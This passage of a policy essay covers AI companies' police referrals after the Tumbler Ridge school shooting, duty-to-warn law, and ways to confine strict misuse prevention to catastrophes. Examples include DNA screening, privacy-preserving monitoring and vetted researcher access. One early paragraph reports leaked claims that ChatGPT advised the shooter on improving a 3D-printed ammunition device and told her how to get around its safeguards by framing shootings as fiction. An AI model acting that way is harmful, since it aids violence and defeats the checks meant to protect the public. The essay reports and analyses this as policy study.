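OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request as of early December.

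OpenAI wanted to keep the shooter's chat logs secret, but on December 3 a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered their release on December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). At the plaintiffs' request, she excluded conversations that gave practical advice on making explosives or other weapons, some of the same information that a misuse filter should have withheld. The logs may show how alarming the conversations were, but not what OpenAI's leaders said to each other about them.

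Some of the contents have already leaked. The magazine Mother Jones, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had made with a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it. It also reported that the chatbot told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional. If this is right, OpenAI's failure went beyond not telling the police.

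### Whether a company has a duty to warn

American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman the psychologist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October 1969.

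The court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. It based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. People now cite the case as the origin of the duty to warn, although the police had received a warning.

The plaintiffs would have to extend *Tarasoff* in two ways, first by showing that OpenAI had a special relationship with its user. A therapist has professional training and meets the patient in person, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read text from strangers. The plaintiffs can answer that some people confide in ChatGPT much as they would in a therapist, and that the reviewers allegedly reached the same conclusion a therapist would have.

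The second difficulty is that the victim may have to be identifiable. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a juvenile offender who had threatened to kill a young child in his neighborhood, and he killed a boy within a day. The California Supreme Court found that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any particular child. A threat against one school might be specific enough, but a general wish to shoot people probably would not be.

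The cases could have a different result in Canada. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada permitted, but did not require, a psychiatrist to reveal confidential information about a man who planned to kill sex workers in Vancouver.

The plaintiffs could still win if they lose on the duty to warn, because they also claim that ChatGPT is a defective product. That claim depends on what the chatbot said to the user, not on whether OpenAI called the police.

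### The incentive not to look

If a company's duty depends on what it knows, the company can reduce its legal risk by knowing less. Suppose one company has staff who review violent conversations and another doesn't. After a shooting, the first company's records may show that an employee read the shooter's plan and did nothing, while the second company has no such records even though it did less to prevent the attack.

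Internet companies faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a defamatory post partly because it moderated its message boards. An earlier court had cleared a competitor, CompuServe, which did not review what people posted. Congress passed a law in 1996 that removed this penalty for moderation, but it is unsettled whether that law protects a company from claims about what its own AI model wrote.

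Legal pressure can also push companies to monitor more. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) counted more than 30 earlier lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms, most of them involving ChatGPT. If courts hold companies liable for failing to notice danger, companies will not be able to avoid liability by not monitoring. A company that already reviews conversations would have reason to report every doubtful case, since a lawsuit over a missed killer could cost it far more than a complaint from someone the police visited by mistake.

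A duty to report does not necessarily make people safer. In "Doing Their Duty" (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted mandatory duty-to-warn laws for therapists with states that did not, and estimated that the laws raised homicides by about 5 percent. The figure is uncertain because many other things affect a state's homicide rate. Patients may have stopped telling therapists about violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. Something similar could happen with AI, since a user who fears a police visit can switch to a downloadable model that nobody monitors.

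### What the companies say they report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's review process. Software flags an account or conversation, and trained staff review it in context, along with the user's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

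This wording is somewhat looser than the threshold OpenAI quoted after the shooting, which specified "serious physical harm". OpenAI also calls its criteria flexible, because a user planning an attack may never mention the target, weapon and time. Flexibility makes sense after Tumbler Ridge, where a strict imminence requirement would have been hard to meet eight months before the attack. But it also makes referrals harder for users to predict.

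On October 30 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, about two a day. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI also gave no figure for mistaken referrals.

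One of the two news stories that OpenAI cited as evidence concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. He allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The police held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

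Rijo got this account from a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC, so some details may be wrong. If the dates are right, the arrest was around June 20, so the referral was not one of the 200 from the third quarter. Without the missing replies, an investigator may not be able to tell whether a man was planning a murder, writing a story or answering a chatbot that kept encouraging him.

OpenAI announced new limits in the same post, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes them in detail. ChatGPT will give all users less information about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them, whatever their reason for asking and even if the information is available elsewhere online. It will also be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence. After several such conversations, OpenAI may temporarily pause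 the account, as Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) also reports.

ChatGPT will give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question "appears harmless", according to *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026). OpenAI guesses who is under 18 from how people use ChatGPT. Adults it mistakes for teenagers can regain ordinary access by proving their age through an outside verification company, but they give up some privacy to do so. OpenAI hasn't said how often it misjudges people's ages.

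The company promises a safety report every six months from early 2027. It has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country, the number of bans or any error rates.

Anthropic has described individual cases but does not appear to publish a comparable count. It told the authorities about the platform that scientists, including the chikungunya researchers, had used to reach Claude from countries where it isn't available. In November 2025 it said it had coordinated with authorities after finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for hacking. These cases involved foreign governments and organized groups, unlike that of the farmer in Brazil, so they don't show how often Anthropic reports an individual who threatens a neighbor.

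### Whether monitoring has spread to ordinary crime

OpenAI's record doesn't fit very well with the sequence that critics of perfect enforcement fear, in which a company builds a monitoring system to stop pandemics and then uses it against lesser crimes. OpenAI was already looking for other crimes when it introduced a biology monitor for its new models in April 2025. In the same half-year, it was sending reports about child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearinghouse that forwards them to the police. Neither this reporting nor the company's monitoring for violence had to be justified by the risk of a pandemic.

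Most of OpenAI's reports are about child abuse. The company sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. That is roughly 300 times as many per quarter as the referrals it announced for violence. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI may submit several reports about one user or one image. US law also requires companies to report child abuse material when they find it, whereas OpenAI decides when to report a threat of violence.

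The system's reach within violent crime has grown. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI loosened its description of the threshold for referrals, then restricted what people can read about past attacks and gave ChatGPT a way to cut off people who dwell on violence. The second story it cited in October was about cyberstalking in Florida. Cyberstalking is a serious crime and can lead to violence, but it does far less harm than a biological weapon could.

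A massacre, an apology and a wave of lawsuits brought about the change, without officials having to demand new powers. This kind of pressure is easy to sympathize with, so it may be harder to resist than a government's request. It also pushes companies only toward reporting more, because no comparable public outcry follows when a company reports a harmless person.

The known referrals concern possible violence, stalking, hacking, weapons research and child abuse, not drug use or unpaid taxes, so they don't yet support the broader fear. But OpenAI's usage rules let it ban people for "illicit activity" in general. The gap between what the company can ban and what it reports to the police is a kind of enforcement slack, which OpenAI can narrow at any time with little extra effort.

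### Why a school shooting is also a strong reason to act

Eight deaths are far fewer than a pandemic could cause, but they are more than enough to justify calling the police. Hardly anyone would excuse a teacher who read a student's detailed plan for a shooting and kept quiet because the school only reported much larger threats. Someone who wants AI companies to report only catastrophic threats has to say what reviewers should do when they find a plan like this while looking for something else. Ignoring it seems indefensible. It would be more consistent to argue that companies shouldn't look for such plans in the first place, which would mean accepting some deaths that they could have prevented.

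Punishment is a weak deterrent for school shooters, as it is for people who release pathogens, because many of these attackers expect to die. But society can survive a shooting that reviewers fail to prevent, so it can weigh each extra referral against the harm that referral does. As an invented example, suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts in a quarter, and ten belong to people who will attack someone.

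| Referral policy | People referred | Future attackers among them | Harmless people referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 5 | 195 |
| Looser | 2,000 | 8 | 1,992 |
| Report every reviewed account | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 |

The looser policy finds three more attackers than the strict one but sends the police to 1,797 more harmless people, or about 600 for each additional attacker. Reporting everyone finds the last two attackers but sends the police to about 4,000 additional harmless people for each. Many people would accept the looser policy if the visits were brief and polite and the police could stop the attack, but far fewer would accept reporting everyone. For a weapon that could kill millions, however, even 4,000 mistaken visits for each attacker might seem justified, so a threshold that is right for pandemics would be too low for most other crimes.

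A police visit can bring armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis, and some of these encounters end in death. OpenAI's worry about distressing young people was reasonable, even though it turned out to be a terrible basis for the decision in this case.

### The objection to private thresholds

A legislature can debate how dangerous a person must seem before a therapist has to break confidentiality, and a court can review what it decides. OpenAI sets its own threshold for reporting users to the police and can change it without telling anyone. Pettit would object to this even if the company always used its power well, because users have no way to make sure that it does.

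Police usually need a judge's approval to get someone's private messages, but not if a company volunteers them. The Stored Communications Act, a US law, restricts how providers disclose people's communications but allows disclosure to the government in an emergency that threatens someone's life. In the dispute over the chat logs, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, users' chats will lack a protection that their email has, and companies will be freer to report people when there is no emergency.

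OpenAI lets people appeal its enforcement decisions, such as bans, but it does not describe a way to contest a police referral. An appeal would do little good once officers had arrived. Warning the user before a referral would often defeat its purpose, so any review has to take place inside the company beforehand or after the referral has been made.

The consequences also depend on which police receive the report. A referral that leads to a conversation in one country could lead to torture in another, or to charges for something that isn't a crime in California. OpenAI's third-quarter total doesn't show whether it sends reports to such governments.

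Some people may stop asking for help. For example, obsessive-compulsive disorder can cause unwanted thoughts of hurting a child or partner, and people with these thoughts are usually horrified by them and rarely act on them. They may tell a chatbot because they are too ashamed to tell a doctor. OpenAI says its reviewers consider context, which should protect many of these users, but a frightened user can't know in advance whether it will protect them.

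### Cases that stay out of sight

When a user who was never reported kills someone, the public finds out. The public may also learn about a reported user if the police arrest them, but an arrest can't prove that the person would have gone through with the plan. The farmer in Brazil, for example, might never have tried to kill his son.

If the police visit someone, decide that the person is harmless and leave, the case will probably never reach the news. The person may not know that an AI company reported them, and has little reason to tell a reporter that they were mistaken for a murderer. Even if mistaken referrals outnumbered correct ones by 20 to 1, the published cases could be almost entirely failures to report and apparently successful arrests.

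Lawsuits have the same bias. The families in Tumbler Ridge can identify what they lost and who might have prevented it. Someone the police questioned for an hour has suffered a smaller harm and may find no lawyer willing to take the case. The public will therefore learn much more from court documents about the reports companies failed to make than about those they made by mistake.

OpenAI could publish how many of its referrals the police closed without taking action. It may not have this number, because the police have no general duty to tell the company how an investigation ended. Even a closed case would be ambiguous, since a police visit might have persuaded someone to give up a real plan.

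## Proposals for prevention confined to catastrophes

If companies used a referral threshold low enough for pandemics for every crime, they would send the police to thousands of harmless people. Several proposals therefore try to confine strict prevention to mass killing. To see how they differ, suppose a university virologist asks an AI model to help her plan experiments on what allows a bird flu virus to spread between mammals. She wants to tell public health laboratories which mutations to watch for. Someone hoping to start a pandemic could send an identical request.

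### Checking orders for DNA

One option is to let people ask AI models what they like and instead control a physical step that few of them take, such as ordering synthetic DNA. Laboratories often buy it from specialist companies, which receive a genetic sequence as text and mail back the molecule. Most of these companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check both the order and the customer, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*.

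Software compares each order for genetic material with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, staff ask who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) recommends a standard set of responses: accept the order, deny it, ask for more information or refer it to the authorities.

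Screening leaves people free to read, ask and discuss. It also examines far fewer people than a chatbot's filter does, so the same error rate produces far fewer false alarms.

The United States tightened its rules on synthetic DNA on November 5, 2026. Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Except for limited offline use, a benchtop machine must block any job that approved screening software has not authorized, which makes it a small impossibility structure. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against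 the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but the agency responsible for testing the screening software will do so only if it receives funding.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded work, which makes up an estimated 25 percent of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Bills in both houses of Congress would help close this gap. In June the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening in an open letter, which FAI announced in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers also have a commercial reason to support a mandate, since suppliers that screen now compete with suppliers that save money by not screening.

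Britain has only voluntary guidance. The government plans to decide by mid-2027 whether to make it law, according to a progress report on the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). Ministers were already considering legislation in August, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would go further than either country by requiring every company that sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with penalties of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the EU expects to adopt it in 2027. Health ministers held their first debate on the act only in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

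Published tests have found very different miss rates. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested several screening programs on a hard set of sequences. After developers updated the software, the programs missed about 3 percent of the sequences most likely to be dangerous. In a test published in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped it. Edison's team tested whole companies, including their staff and customer checks, rather than just updated software, which is closer to what an attacker would have faced at the time.

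The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 percent to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, which would be a large improvement (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are weak. This secrecy is sensible, but would make it harder for the public to judge how well screening works.

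Peresson and Stadler cite a RAND Europe estimate that mandatory screening in the EU would avoid about €6 of losses for every €1 spent, and that its benefits would be more than 20 times those of voluntary measures. Any such estimate depends on the likelihood of an attack, the same quantity that nobody can measure for misuse filters.

A few emails would probably be enough for the virologist to get the DNA she ordered, since her university can confirm who she is, but a virologist with the same job and bad intentions would probably get it too.

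### Learning only what is necessary

An AI company needs to know roughly how people use its models, but it may not need to read their conversations. In "Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency" (2020), Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel and co-authors describe systems that let someone learn the answer to an agreed question and nothing else. For example, a bartender who checks a driver's license to see whether a customer is old enough also sees her name and address. A digital credential could show only whether she is old enough.

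The paper divides the problem into five parts:

- Input privacy lets a computer process data that its operator can't read.
- Output privacy limits what anyone can work out about individuals from the result.
- Input verification lets people check that the data are genuine.
- Output verification lets them check that the computer ran the agreed program.
- Flow governance determines who can change the rules, for example by requiring several organizations to approve a change.

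Anthropic's Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, applies some of these ideas to chatbots. An AI model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, the model gives each group a title, and the system drops groups with too few people. Staff can then see, without reading any conversations, that many users are debugging websites, for example. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. Anthropic also used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although their individual messages looked harmless.

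Clio is badly suited to finding one dangerous person, because it drops small groups on purpose. Differential privacy, a stricter method of protecting individuals in published statistics, makes this limit exact. A program M adds random noise to its results so that

P(M(D) = s) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) = s)

for every possible result s and any two sets of data, D and D′, that differ only in one person's entry. The operator chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. If ε is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely when the virologist asks about weapons as when she asks about recipes. An analyst who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that she is asking about weapons can therefore end up at no more than about 2.7 in a million. An attacker gets exactly the same protection.

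Structured transparency also allows a design that could find individuals. A sealed computer could scan every conversation, discard the harmless ones unread, and show staff only the accounts that meet an agreed test. This is close to Bambauer's filtered dragnet. It protects people the computer doesn't flag. But attackers are so rare that most flagged people would probably be innocent, and the virologist is much more likely than most users to be wrongly flagged.

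Anthropic makes a similar exception to Clio's privacy rules. In safety investigations, a small number of authorized staff can trace a suspicious group back to individual accounts.

Clio could still help the virologist by letting the company compare the filter's decisions across groups and see which harmless users it keeps blocking. Anthropic has used Clio this way and found that its safety systems had wrongly flagged people discussing combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. But there are far fewer virologists than Dungeons & Dragons players, and their group may be small enough for Clio to drop.

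### Trusted access for vetted researchers

Since the virologist's question looks the same as an attacker's, a company has to find out more about her. Under trusted access, the company checks users and lets those who pass use capabilities that it blocks for everyone else.

Companies started with cybersecurity. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets individuals verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of their security teams. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, through a program called Project Glasswing. It aimed to help them find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had equally capable models. The same month, OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to approved business customers in the United States.

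These programs exclude many people with good reasons to apply. When GPT-Rosalind launched, a drug company in Boston could apply, but a virologist in Lagos or São Paulo couldn't, even though she might be the first to see a new outbreak. Project Glasswing favored organizations that run widely used software over independent researchers, who also find many flaws. The companies that run these programs decide whom to admit, and they have a commercial reason to prefer large customers.

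A government could set the criteria instead. The FBI already checks everyone who handles the most dangerous pathogens in American laboratories, using grounds for exclusion that Congress wrote into law, such as a felony conviction. AI companies could accept that clearance as proof of trustworthiness. This would give applicants clearer rules than a company's private judgment, but it would not help scientists in other countries.

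Vetting can also fail. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before he could be tried, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, almost any trusted access program would have admitted the attacker.

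The risk of misuse therefore grows with the size of a program. If one vetted scientist in 100,000 would misuse their access (an invented figure), a program with 5,000 members has about a 5 percent chance of including such a person, and one with 100,000 members has about a 63 percent chance. Expanding the program to be fairer to the virologist in Lagos also makes it slightly more dangerous. Members' accounts need protection too, since contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview in the same month that Project Glasswing began.

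If the virologist's university joins, she gets her answer, but the company must also decide whether to help with her project. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), a US policy from July 2026 treats some research as too risky to pursue, including dangerous gain-of-function work, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Her experiments could fall into that category even if she is trustworthy.

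### Laws that bind the enforcer

A company could use any of these systems against lesser offenses, and OpenAI's monitoring already covers much more than catastrophes. One safeguard is to allow the most intrusive tools only against a closed list of harms.

One possible definition is in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which describes a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. But the law uses this definition to determine which risks companies must assess, and doesn't stop them from monitoring for others. The 50-person threshold would also have excluded the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so a company that kept to it would sometimes have to ignore a planned massacre or make an exception.

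Closed lists tend to grow. A 1968 US law lists the crimes for which a federal judge may approve a wiretap. Congress has added to that list many times, and for decades drug cases have accounted for nearly half or more of all wiretaps.

Limits on reuse have a mixed record. In 2020 Singapore's government promised to use data from its COVID-19 app only to trace infections. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could obtain the data and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then restricted police use to seven kinds of serious crime, which was narrower than before but still broke the original promise.

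Germany's law on truck tolls is stricter and forbids using the toll records for anything else, including criminal investigations. When a truck driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on the country's motorways between 2008 and 2013, the police could not search the toll records for him and caught him by setting up their own license-plate readers. The German rule was a statute with no exception for serious crimes. Singapore's original promise was only a statement, and the police's general power to demand data overrode it. An AI company's promise about its own data is closer to Singapore's.

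Deleting data protects people even if a later government or management changes the rules. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, but its privacy policy allows it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven years. The virologist's conversations are among the most likely to be kept. Shorter limits would protect her better but make it harder to notice an attacker who works slowly. The US rule for DNA suppliers favors detection even more, since it sets a minimum retention period of eight years and NTI's account of the rule includes no maximum.

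The 1968 wiretap law also requires the authorities to notify the target, normally within 90 days after the surveillance ends. A similar rule for police referrals would let people the police have cleared learn of the report and contest the record. When a company blocks a question, it can immediately give its reason and offer an appeal.

Outside auditors could check whether a company keeps these promises. Anthropic has begun giving embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants legislation to include such evaluators throughout the industry. His proposal mainly addresses the danger from AI models. An auditor meant to protect users would also need to count wrongly blocked researchers, check what staff looked at, and report any use of the data for harms outside the list.

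An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider. A section of the Patriot Act that had once allowed the mass collection of Americans' phone records lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to renew it. But Congress renewed Section 702, which allows agencies to collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that the FBI had improperly searched those messages about 278,000 times, including for people arrested at protests. After the FBI tightened its rules, its searches for information on Americans fell from nearly 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. Court supervision apparently restrained the FBI more than repeated expiry dates did, although the prospect of another vote probably gave the agency a reason to improve.

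These proposals would not get the virologist an answer, because her question concerns a kind of harm that would be on the list. But they would give her a reason for the refusal and someone to appeal to, and they would keep her questions from immigration officials and from police officers investigating something else.

### Preparing for an attack that gets through

Society can also reduce the damage from an attack, so that prevention doesn't have to be perfect. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many. She would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the new US policy. Better vaccine production would save lives even if no one ever attempted an attack, whereas a misuse filter would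 not.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) calls for at least as much attention to how AI can improve biosecurity as to how AI threatens it. Britain is funding work on both. In October its government announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen defenses against biological threats, with up to £300 million of public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

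Detection has improved too. Eighteen British hospital sites are setting up respiratory metagenomics, which reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample, so doctors don't have to guess the germ in advance. The UK government reports that diagnosis takes seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. These results come from patients already severely ill, so a germ could have been spreading for some time before a hospital found it.

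The main objection is that some attacks would spread faster than any vaccine. The first COVID-19 vaccine took almost 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. Britain supports an international goal of cutting this to 100 days for the next pandemic. Suppose that goal is met, 100 people are infected when doctors detect an engineered germ, and infections double at a constant rate until the vaccine is ready.

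| Situation | Infected at detection | Doubling time | Infected after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other defenses | 100 | 5 days | 105 million |
| Detection 10 days earlier | 25 | 5 days | 26 million |
| Masks and cleaner air | 100 | 10 days | 102,000 |

In this example, slowing the germ's spread helps far more than detecting it ten days sooner. A fast vaccine is therefore not enough without measures that work against an unfamiliar germ from the first day, such as stockpiled masks and better ventilation. In real epidemics, cases don't double so steadily, because people change their behavior. Making and delivering billions of doses would also take much longer than 100 days.

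Software patches have a similar weakness. Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix, including many in British hospitals. AI can find flaws and write patches faster, but someone still has to install them on hospital equipment that can't easily be switched off.

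Resilience can be worthwhile even if it can't stop every attack, because it can let prevention be less strict. In an earlier example, a filter could block 20 million harmless questions a year before it did more harm than good. If vaccines, masks and early detection halved the harm from the catastrophe, that limit would fall to 10 million, and a company could justify a less strict filter. If a germ would kill billions despite these defenses, the argument for strict prevention hardly changes.

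The virologist's work is part of resilience. Laboratories can recognize a dangerous mutation sooner if someone has already shown what it does, and vaccine makers can prepare for it. But her experiments could also create a virus that spreads more easily, and her results could help an attacker even if her laboratory never has an accident. The chikungunya grant application that Anthropic's filter blocked involved the same mix of benefits and risks.

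As a reasonable compromise, the model could discuss the general science of transmissibility with anyone, but help plan new experiments only if the laboratory is vetted and an independent body has approved the project. The DNA supplier would check any order separately. A virologist might wait weeks for approval, and one in a country without such a body might never get it.
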